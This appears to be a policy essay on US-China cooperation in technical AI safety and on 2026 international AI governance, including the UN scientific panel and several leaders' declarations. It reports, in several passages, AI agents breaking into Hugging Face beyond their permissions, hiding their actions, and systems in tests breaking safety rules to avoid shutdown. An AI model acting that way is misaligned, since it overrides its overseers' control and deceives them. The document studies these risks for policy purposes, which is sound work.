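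Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, try to identify which kinds of safety research carry the least danger of this sort. The 22 co-authors include Bengio and staff of the Safe AI Forum, which hosts the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so they probably started out sympathetic to cooperation. None of them works at a Chinese institution, so their list of dangers is a better guide to Western governments' worries than to Beijing's.

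### Four risks of working with a rival

The first risk is that joint work makes AI more capable everywhere. A country that wanted the improvement for itself would regret this, as would anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast.

Joint work could also help the rival more than it helps the country that shares. This worries whichever country is ahead, since it has more to lose. The rival might benefit from the results, or from the knowledge and equipment it receives to take part.

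Some projects would expose secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage AI agents could do to a country's computer networks, researchers need to know where those networks are weak, and few governments would tell a rival that.

Finally, a partner might use the project to do harm. It could hide a backdoor (a secret way to gain access) in software that both countries then rely on, or use shared computers for something dangerous.

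Universities and companies already follow rules on foreign partners. A university may have to check a partner's military links and whether it is on any sanctions lists, and American companies must report some foreign investments to the government. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these rules take account of the particular technology. A university can use them to assess a partner, but not to decide whether a test for AI deception is safer to share than a test for hacking.

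### Four areas of research compared

The paper applies the four risks to four areas of safety research. Verification mechanisms are ways to confirm claims about an AI system, such as how much compute was used to train it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common format for reporting accidents. Infrastructure means the computers and software researchers use, and evaluations are tests of what models can do. The table summarizes the arguments for each area.

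| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Extra help for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely if it only confirms known facts | Small in many cases | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | Hidden flaws in the checking tools |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Small if the rules stay general | No direct sabotage, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |
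| Infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Depends on what the partners build on | Misuse of computers, hidden backdoors |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Real, if partners share ways to get the most out of a model | High for subjects like cyberattacks | Small for shared questions, larger for joint access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not think governments should avoid the latter two. They rank the four areas only by risk and don't compare their benefits.

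Rival states can share research on verification relatively safely because an inspector can confirm a fact without learning much else. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, allowed members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much detail the cameras would capture. Similarly, an inspector could use an instrument that measured how much computing a data centre had done but revealed nothing about the AI model. To guard against backdoors, the two countries could develop the instrument in public and pay anyone who found a flaw.

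However, these areas are broad, and the risk varies widely within each. Verification, for example, includes both methods for marking AI-generated pictures and devices that report on a chip's activity. Such a device could require detailed knowledge of the chip, which the American government is especially reluctant to share with China. Among evaluations, testing whether a model makes up facts is fairly harmless, but testing whether it can hack into a bank may require the partners to share hacking methods.

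Governments face a trade-off because the tests that are safest to share mostly concern the dangers that worry them least. Verification is the best candidate for joint work, largely because it avoids this problem. An agreement between rivals needs it, and both sides are more likely to trust a tool they helped build.

### A shared test and a shared training method

An American institute and a Chinese one might both worry about AI agents that keep working after a person tells them to stop. They could share ways to measure the problem or ways to fix it.

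To measure it, they agree on 400 simulated tasks, the point in each at which the agent gets the order to stop, and what counts as disobeying. Each institute then runs the test on the same open-weight model. Say the agent disobeys 10 per cent of the time. Chance alone gives each result a standard error of

*√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points*

Two careful runs would then seldom differ by more than about 4 points. A larger gap would suggest the institutes were running the test differently, and they could find out how before testing anything secret. Each could then run the test at home on its own country's private models and send the other only the score.

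The fix would be a training method that makes agents pay attention to instructions. Suppose that the best American agent completes 50 per cent of long tasks and loses another 25 per cent because it ignores what people tell it. The best Chinese agent completes 40 per cent and loses 40 per cent for the same reason. If the new method halves those losses, and the rescued tasks all succeed, the figures become:

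| | Completed before | Completed after |
|---|---|---|
| American agent | 50% | 62.5% |
| Chinese agent | 40% | 60% |
| American lead | 10 points | 2.5 points |

These invented numbers illustrate the first two risks together. Both agents become more useful, and most of the American lead disappears. An official in Washington could reasonably call this a transfer of technology, even if everyone involved cared only about safety.

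Agreeing on the test doesn't immediately change either agent, but it isn't completely safe, because a developer who can measure an ability can also train for it. Testers also learn tricks for getting the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which testers found useful and developers later built into some products. The partners could share the questions and the scoring rule but keep such tricks to themselves, though their scores would then be harder to compare.

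The test's results are also harder to verify than the training method. A government could lie about a private model's score, but the other side can check a training method by trying it. This is one reason to develop verifiable audits, which would let outsiders confirm reported results.

Sharing the training method may still be sensible. A country that is ahead gains by giving a safety technique away if

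*fall in the chance of an accident abroad × harm that accident would do at home > value of the lead given up*

The United States seems to have reasoned like this in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and they did not make the weapons more powerful. AI safety techniques that resemble those locks would be good to share. A reliable way to stop a model copying itself without permission might be one, provided it did not also make the model more capable.

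### How much American and Chinese researchers already work together

Researchers are already collaborating, although their governments have not settled these questions. Americans and Chinese collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often write papers with Americans, and it was still ahead in 2022, the last year with complete data. But most American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author.

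More recent figures suggest that the ties have survived without growing much. *Wired* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference (2.7 per cent) had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 per cent) in 2024. These papers cover the whole field, so the figures don't show whether joint work on safety is growing.

Researchers have moved between countries in much larger proportions than joint papers suggest. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38 per cent of leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37 per cent in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment later traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. That is reassuring for American laboratories, but the study covered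 only people who had already arrived, so it cannot show how many younger researchers decided not to come.

Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing shows how hard it is to say who benefits from such ties. Microsoft set it up in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks, which made it practical to train models with many more layers. Developers around the world now use the idea. Kaiming He moved to Facebook and then to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

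Sanctions have occasionally interfered with ordinary scientific work. In 2019 the IEEE, an American engineering society that publishes journals and sponsors AI conferences, stopped employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers because the American government had put Huawei on a trade blacklist. Chinese scientists protested, and the society lifted the ban within days, after officials clarified the rules. In March 2026 the organisers of the AI conference NeurIPS published a rule that appeared to exclude a wide range of Chinese institutions. Chinese scientific bodies threatened a boycott, and the organisers narrowed the rule and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. Both restrictions went further than the law required, so clearer guidance from the American government would protect some cooperation without any change in policy.

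China's research links with Europe are easier than those with the United States. Zeng Yi, who works in China, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at a British university, jointly led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published. Contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and several European universities, but not from any American university or AI developer. The report recommends that countries coordinate their safety tests, verification and incident reporting, much of which Bucknall and colleagues would class as lower-risk. It leaves out military uses, which probably made it easier to write.

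### What national institutes have tested together

Government institutes have gone further than university researchers by testing the same models side by side, but China did not take part. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it made up facts not found in a text it had to summarise or answer questions about. The testers found that small differences in method could noticeably change the results. This matters a great deal to rivals, who would be quick to suspect cheating if their scores did not match.

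Singapore led a second exercise in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. Testers tried to get two models to help with crimes, reveal private information or otherwise break their own rules. The models' safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. The testers also used AI to grade some of the answers, but found that people still had to check the grades. A third exercise, in 2025, tested whether agents would leak data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Its main lessons were again about method. An agent can reach a harmless result by a dangerous route, so testers have to read through its steps as well as check the result.

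Two members have also done more sensitive work together. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1, conducted before its release. They tested the model's skills in hacking, biology and software development. It solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 per cent.

The pattern fits what Bucknall and colleagues would predict. Ten members could share questions about a model that anyone can download, but only two very close allies jointly examined an unreleased model for dangerous abilities. The exercises show that much of the difficulty lies in ordinary scientific matters, such as using the same settings, but they can't show how rivals would behave. Britain and Singapore have published the testing software used in the first exercise, so a Chinese institute could repeat most of that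 exercise without joining the network or asking for anyone's secrets.

### Chips, copied models and blocked access

The American government has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. By late 2026 Chinese buyers could get Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, only under licence. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 20 November that they had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own chips. Four days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened the rules again, including those on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

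These controls rule out some kinds of joint research almost by definition. One idea in the Bucknall paper is an international computing cluster for safety research. Chinese scientists who logged in from Beijing would be doing what the US government is trying to prevent, even if the project was worthwhile. Joint work on devices that monitor chips would be nearly as difficult.

An earlier report from the same Chinese-led programme, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), argues that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate. The second claim is plausible, but a Chinese organisation would probably make it whether or not it was true. An American official could answer that a country with a comfortable lead can spend more time on safety. Both could be right, since a lead might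 make American companies more careful and Chinese scientists less willing to help them.

Copying is another source of distrust. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and training their own models on the answers. Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, is common, and the dispute was about permission and scale. Anthropic competes with these developers and supports stricter export controls, and few outsiders can check its accusation.

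Copying makes joint testing harder because testers and copiers both send a model many questions. If testers ran the 400 stop-order tasks ten times each, they would collect 4,000 records, or 0.025 per cent of what Anthropic says the copiers took. A company could limit testers to that number. The limit wouldn't fully protect the model, since distillation can work with very few examples, but records of whether an agent obeyed an order to stop aren't very valuable to copy. MiniMax staff contributed to the World Internet Conference's 2026 report, so at least one of the accused companies is also taking part in the discussion about common tests.

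The restrictions of June 2026 were much blunter. The White House barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company cut off everyone. Many leading researchers in America came from abroad, so a rule based on nationality can stop safety work inside an American laboratory as easily as it stops spying. A rule based on the project, the place and the level of access would do less damage, but officials would need technical staff to apply it.

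Even allies have had trouble sharing access to AI models. Until October, the Trump administration stopped American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to new models, although the two countries had tested o1 together less than two years before. Britain has spent years building trust with Washington and has one of the world's most experienced testing teams. If Britain could lose access, Chinese testers have little prospect of getting any for now. But the administration lifted the block, which suggests that such decisions can change quickly when officials want them to.

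### What the two governments agreed in September

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue of 2026 in September, as part of a round of trade talks. The Biden administration had held a separate one in Geneva in May 2024. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American team and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese one. Both are mainly responsible for economic policy, so scientists who want to influence the dialogue have to go through officials who are also negotiating tariffs.

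*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes two written accounts of President Xi's visit to Washington that month. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November". Both said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and that the countries would set up a communication channel for incidents.

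The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and went on writing "artificial intelligence". The disagreement is trivial, but it shows that one government's account of an agreement may differ from the other's.

Neither text explains the channel's purpose in any detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at once that nobody had defined an incident or said what each side would tell the other. Almost eight weeks later, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument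 that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for a channel to work, the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought they would be likely to use it if an AI agent got into websites or networks in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

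The first of those steps may take the longest. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A government cannot warn a rival about an accident that its own companies have hidden from it. Even an honest company can discover an incident too late for a hotline to help. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI did not discover suspicious activity until six days after the attack ended.

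### What the November meetings produced

Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he hoped to use the meetings to set up the warning channel and exchange standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that he had earlier suggested the talks could also cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to people outside governments. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety had been asking for work on much the same subjects.

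Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC about their unwritten understanding on military AI. He said humans should always take part in the decisions and AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz.

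The American description also leaves open whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised by Centrum.cz. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person would then be involved in every decision without really making any. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

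The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. It is unclear whether the two teams met that day or agreed on anything.

The commitments therefore vary a good deal in how firm they are:

| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | In writing | In writing |
| Channel for incidents | In writing, without a threshold | In writing, without a threshold |
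| Checks on advanced models before release | Bessent's remarks about the agenda | Not in the public summary |
| Humans involved in major military actions | Bessent's remarks after the summit | A general line about human control |
| Action plan for stable relations | No matching text known | Reported by state media, with no stated role for AI |

The last row comes from Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), which also reports that the two armed forces held their fourth meeting on crisis communication in early November. The two countries therefore have some practice in warning each other about ships and aircraft, which they could draw on for AI.

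Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the two countries' relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to give much away. This is a good reason to expect little progress on shared training methods or shared computers, but a weaker reason to expect little on the incident channel, because neither side would lose its position in the race by using it.

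Scientists could help most by supplying the missing definition of an incident. Such a definition would be a protocol in the sense Bucknall and colleagues use, and they suggest it as a subject for cooperation. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report already defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, violation of rights or loss of property. This would be too broad for a hotline because it would cover a biased hiring program, and also too narrow because it would miss an agent that got past its safeguards but was noticed before it did any damage, as happened with one of OpenAI's agents in September.

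Chinese and American researchers could take 50 publicly reported AI incidents, decide separately which ones deserved a call to the other government, and compare their answers. They would not need chips, secret data or access to anyone's models. Their disagreements would show where one government might expect a warning that the other saw no reason to send.

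## Whether governments have acted on scientific advice about AI

A shared definition of an AI incident would be useful only if governments adopted it, and scientists can't make them do so. Governments have at least asked for scientists' advice. Since 2023 they have set up two large scientific assessments of AI, and in the autumn of 2026 several leaders signed statements that repeat some of scientists' earlier requests. None of these statements is legally binding, and neither the United States nor China signed the most ambitious one.

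### The International AI Safety Report

The older assessment began at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that 30 countries, the EU and the UN agreed to it there, and that he became its chair. The IPCC, the climate panel, was the model. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

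The *International AI Safety Report* gives governments less control than the IPCC does. Government nominees comment on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide what to include. The chair has ultimate responsibility for it, according to the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), published by Britain's science ministry, DSIT. A government can object to a sentence through its nominee but, unlike an IPCC delegation, can't block it.

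Digital Watch's *New AI safety report highlights control concerns* summarises the 2026 edition. The experts found that AI systems had improved sharply at reasoning, coding and scientific tasks but were still unreliable. Safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber misuse had improved, but people still had trouble overseeing the systems. The experts also covered more everyday harms, such as deepfakes and emotional reliance on AI companions.

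The report's main limit is that its writers summarise existing research, so they have little to work with when nobody outside a company has studied something. They also don't recommend policies, which makes it hard to say whether any government has followed their advice. A yearly report dates quickly in this field, so in autumn 2025 they added two short updates between editions. Readers who distrust the strongest warnings about AI may also distrust the report, because Bengio has signed many of those warnings and has the final say on its contents.

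*Time* magazine reported in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face breach, that the United States had declined to back the second edition. The US government has more influence over frontier developers than any other government.

### The United Nations panel

The newer assessment comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In September 2024, a group of experts advising the UN asked for a scientific panel modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Governments accepted the idea that month in a broader agreement on digital technology. The General Assembly founded the panel on 26 August 2025, according to the panel's website.

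The panel's job is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report, with shorter briefs on urgent subjects between reports. It is not allowed to cover military AI, so governments have no equivalent UN assessment of that subject, on which Trump and Xi reached their unwritten understanding in November.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. UN bodies reviewed the applications, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The Associated Press reported that 117 countries voted in favour, including China, Russia and many American allies. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach by the UN.

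Two Americans still joined it, since members serve in a personal capacity. Their terms last three years, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The 40 members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. Eight members are from African countries.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, about four months after its first meeting. Its members wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI were lacking, and that there were "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents would follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had already broken safety rules to avoid being shut down. Ten days after the report was published, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

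The members also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments want evidence before they act, but by the time it exists, it may be too late to act. For example, a government that waits for proof that agents can escape may not get it until one does. But acting early risks writing rules for a danger that never appears, which was Frazier's worry about hasty regulation. The panel can't remove this dilemma, but yearly reports and quick briefs shorten the wait for evidence.

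The panel's report gives governments less help in choosing which rules to adopt. The panel counted dozens of policies and other instruments already in use around the world, but found only limited evidence of how well they work. It describes its role as informing policy without prescribing it. The report represents a broad consensus, and members don't have to agree with every point.

The scientists made no recommendation, but Guterres told governments at the launch, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

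### The September brief on loss of control

On 21 September the panel published its first brief, on the Hugging Face breach. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that such a loss needs three conditions: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three had occurred together at OpenAI.

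The panel gave two explanations for the breach. The first is that OpenAI neglected basic computer security. According to the brief, as quoted by Common Dreams, network isolation, password and key handling, monitoring and the response all failed. The second, more serious explanation is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

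What governments should ask for depends on why an agent fails. A more capable agent should fail less if the cause is a lack of skill, but greater skill can make the problem worse if the agent pursues the wrong goal, because it gets better at finding loopholes. Better network isolation would help in both cases, but developers would also have to change how they train agents to address the wrong goal.

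The panel based its brief on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a summary on its website. The brief therefore depended partly on OpenAI's own account. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider, but made no recommendations.

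Some of the coverage presented the panel's brief as a call for action, though it only set out options. dpa-AFX's article, for example, was titled *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The confusion is understandable, because Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards". Including recommendations in its publicity will make it harder for the panel to convince hostile governments that it only reports the science.

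### Independence from governments or involvement by them

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes how governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the UN's AI panel. His bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and the final design is closer to what they wanted.

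The case for independence is that scientists must be able to publish findings that governments dislike. If every government had needed to approve the September brief line by line, the American delegation could have objected to almost any sentence about an American company. The panel published the brief 26 days after OpenAI's technical report, while IPCC assessments take six or seven years. Oweke notes that agreeing on the procedures for those assessments has become harder as climate change has become more political.

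The case for government involvement is that governments are more likely to use a report they helped to shape, and can ask the questions their ministers need answered. Oweke warns that scientists who are completely cut off from governments may produce work that policymakers find irrelevant. He also thinks that too much involvement would damage the panel's credibility, so he and the richer countries disagree about how much involvement there should be.

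The IPCC's record only partly supports involving governments in scientific panels, since governments have accepted its findings but have not cut emissions to match. An independent panel may not gain even that acceptance. The United States voted against the UN's AI panel, over which no government has a veto. Washington objected to the UN having any role, and a different drafting procedure would probably not have changed its position.

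A reasonable compromise would be for governments to propose questions and comment publicly on drafts, while the scientists control the answers. The panel has said that it is ready to take on new tasks from UN members. Governments could, for instance, ask it which incidents deserve a warning to other countries, which would give them a reason to read the answer.

Nearly everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies. By Oweke's count, four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American ones, and he doubts that the protection will work. But excluding company researchers would deprive the panel of knowledge about frontier models that outsiders lack. The founding resolution set out no process for settling the panel's rules of procedure. The IPCC's rules include a policy on conflicts of interest. Clear rules on when a member must stand aside would help,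 especially for briefs about a particular company.

### Poorer countries and people who are not scientists

AI affects poorer countries, but they have little control over it. The panel's July report cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. If only countries with that expertise chose the evidence, perhaps nobody would check how a model behaves for a farmer who speaks Hausa or a clinic in rural Pakistan.

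Wide membership also has a scientific benefit, because researchers who speak languages that are scarce in training data are more likely to notice when a model or its safeguards work badly in them. It may also make governments more likely to act on a report, since a Ugandan official, for example, has some reason to trust one that a Ugandan scientist helped to write.

The drawback of choosing the panel partly by region is that it leaves fewer places for people who have trained or tested frontier models. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, but the two countries have only four of the 40 seats. This would be a serious weakness if the panel dealt only with escaping AI agents, but its seven subject areas also include health, education, the economy, human rights and children, where relevant experience is much more widely spread.

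Membership doesn't give a country the means to act on the scientific advice it receives. At a summit in November, Guterres said that a UN-supported network for building AI expertise had 27 centres in five regions, and that he had proposed a global fund for the same purpose. If countries can test models themselves, they will depend less on what developers or richer governments tell them.

Some of the panel's members aren't natural scientists or engineers. Maria Ressa, who chairs it with Bengio, is a journalist; Mark Coeckelbergh is a philosopher; and Sonia Livingstone studies children's lives online. Supporters of including them argue that researchers overlook harms they haven't measured. For example, a teacher may see pupils becoming dependent on a chatbot years before anyone publishes a trial.

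The usual objection to giving personal accounts the same weight as controlled studies is that a teacher's account, for example, shows that a harm exists but not how common it is. A panel that weighted them equally would lose authority. The UN has asked the panel to assess evidence and invited companies, academics and campaigners to a separate Global Dialogue, which partly separates the two roles. But people who take part only in the Dialogue have no say in which questions the panel studies. The panel says it will take the Dialogue's outcomes into account, which could reduce the problem if the panel then changes which questions it studies.

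### From Geneva to Bridgetown

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, ending four days before the Hugging Face breach began. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups were due to discuss how to regulate AI, according to UN News (2026). The General Assembly had created the Dialogue for discussion and gave it no power to make rules. The second will take place in New York in May 2027 and use the panel's next annual report as a starting point, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

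Leaders went further on 21 September, the day the panel published its brief. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at the UN. Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), although many reports described the call as a declaration by 22 countries. Two of the leaders were Finnish, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission.

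The declaration calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access. It calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

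Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of its UN connection. Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20 would take up the idea. These remarks come from a Politico report relayed by DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

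The United States and China did not sign the declaration. Neither did Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*, and DCNews adds Italy and Poland. By the panel's figures, the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so the signatories have at most about 10 per cent. Developers want customers in the signatory countries, which include Germany and Canada, but the declaration contains no threat to restrict access to those markets.

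The declaration is not binding, creates no agency and sets no capability thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Critics wanted governments to use the powers they already have. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, said that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws with prison sentences or very large fines (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to license AI developers, hold them liable for harm and shut unsafe companies out of its market.

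On 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together remotely for the Paris Call for AI Security. According to Libnanews (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. Tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

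Britain and Japan, which were missing in September, took part this time. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, planned to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. The promised directory would still help scientists, who could compare companies' results without asking each company for them.

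Barbados and the UN co-hosted the last of these meetings, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, on 23 November. Guterres called for an international framework to manage AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (WAM, 2026). He suggested that countries start with comparable tests, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents, but did not want them all to adopt the same rules.

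The table compares these steps with what scientists and other expert advisers had already requested.

| Step | Earlier request | Result | Who signed or took part | Who stayed out or opposed it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel, 2025–26 | A scientific panel like the IPCC (UN advisers, 2024) | A panel with yearly reports and shorter briefs | 117 countries voted for its members | The US and Paraguay voted against | The panel exists by UN resolution, but no state has to follow its findings |
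| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | A regular policy dialogue (UN advisers, 2024) | A two-day discussion, with another due in 2027 | Governments, companies, academics and civil society | Unclear | No |
| Finnish-Norwegian declaration, September | Mandatory tests, verification and an international body (Venice, 2024, and Shanghai, 2025) | A call for tests and shared incident reports, and for states to explore an institution | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | The US, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and others | No |
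| Paris Call, November | Independent tests and incident reports (Shanghai, 2025, and the October 2026 letter) | Promises on disclosure, ways to interrupt models and a public directory of results | France, Finland and other governments, with seven companies | Unclear | No |
| Bridgetown summit, November | Common ways to measure risk (Singapore, 2025) | An appeal by Guterres for an international framework; no agreed text known | Barbados and the UN as hosts | Unclear | No |

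Governments have been quickest to accept advice that requires little of them. They founded a panel within a year of the experts' request, but the panel does not restrain any developer. They have also begun to use the scientists' language about verification and capability thresholds. They have not adopted any of the red lines proposed in Beijing in 2024, and the London signatories' request for a legal compact has led only to more voluntary commitments.

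### Whether the advice or the incidents caused these steps

The scientists' advice and the Hugging Face breach both came before the September declaration, so the order of events cannot show which caused it. The declaration mentions both, first describing AI systems that got around test safeguards and entered real systems without permission, then citing warnings from "leading scientists and executives".

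The timing suggests that the incidents mattered a great deal. Scientists had asked for mandatory tests and an international body since at least 2024, but for almost two years governments responded at the UN mainly with a panel and a forum. Two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, leaders of 20 countries asked for tests and an institution. The report on cash.ch also says that accounts of what the latest AI systems could do prompted the request. But other things changed over the summer too, including the systems' abilities and the number of warnings from inside the companies.

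Støre, however, told Norwegian media that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from representatives of AI companies, according to Anews. Amodei had published his call to pace AI development nine days earlier. If Støre's account is right, scientists inside the companies may have influenced governments more by persuading their employers than by writing to ministers. Politicians may also find a warning more convincing when it comes from someone who stands to lose money by it.

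Governments have issued joint statements on AI risk without a breach to prompt them. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The breach of 2026 was not enough to bring the United States and China back to a joint statement.

The panel's membership offers another rough test. If having a scientist on the panel made governments more receptive, countries with members should have signed the declaration more often:

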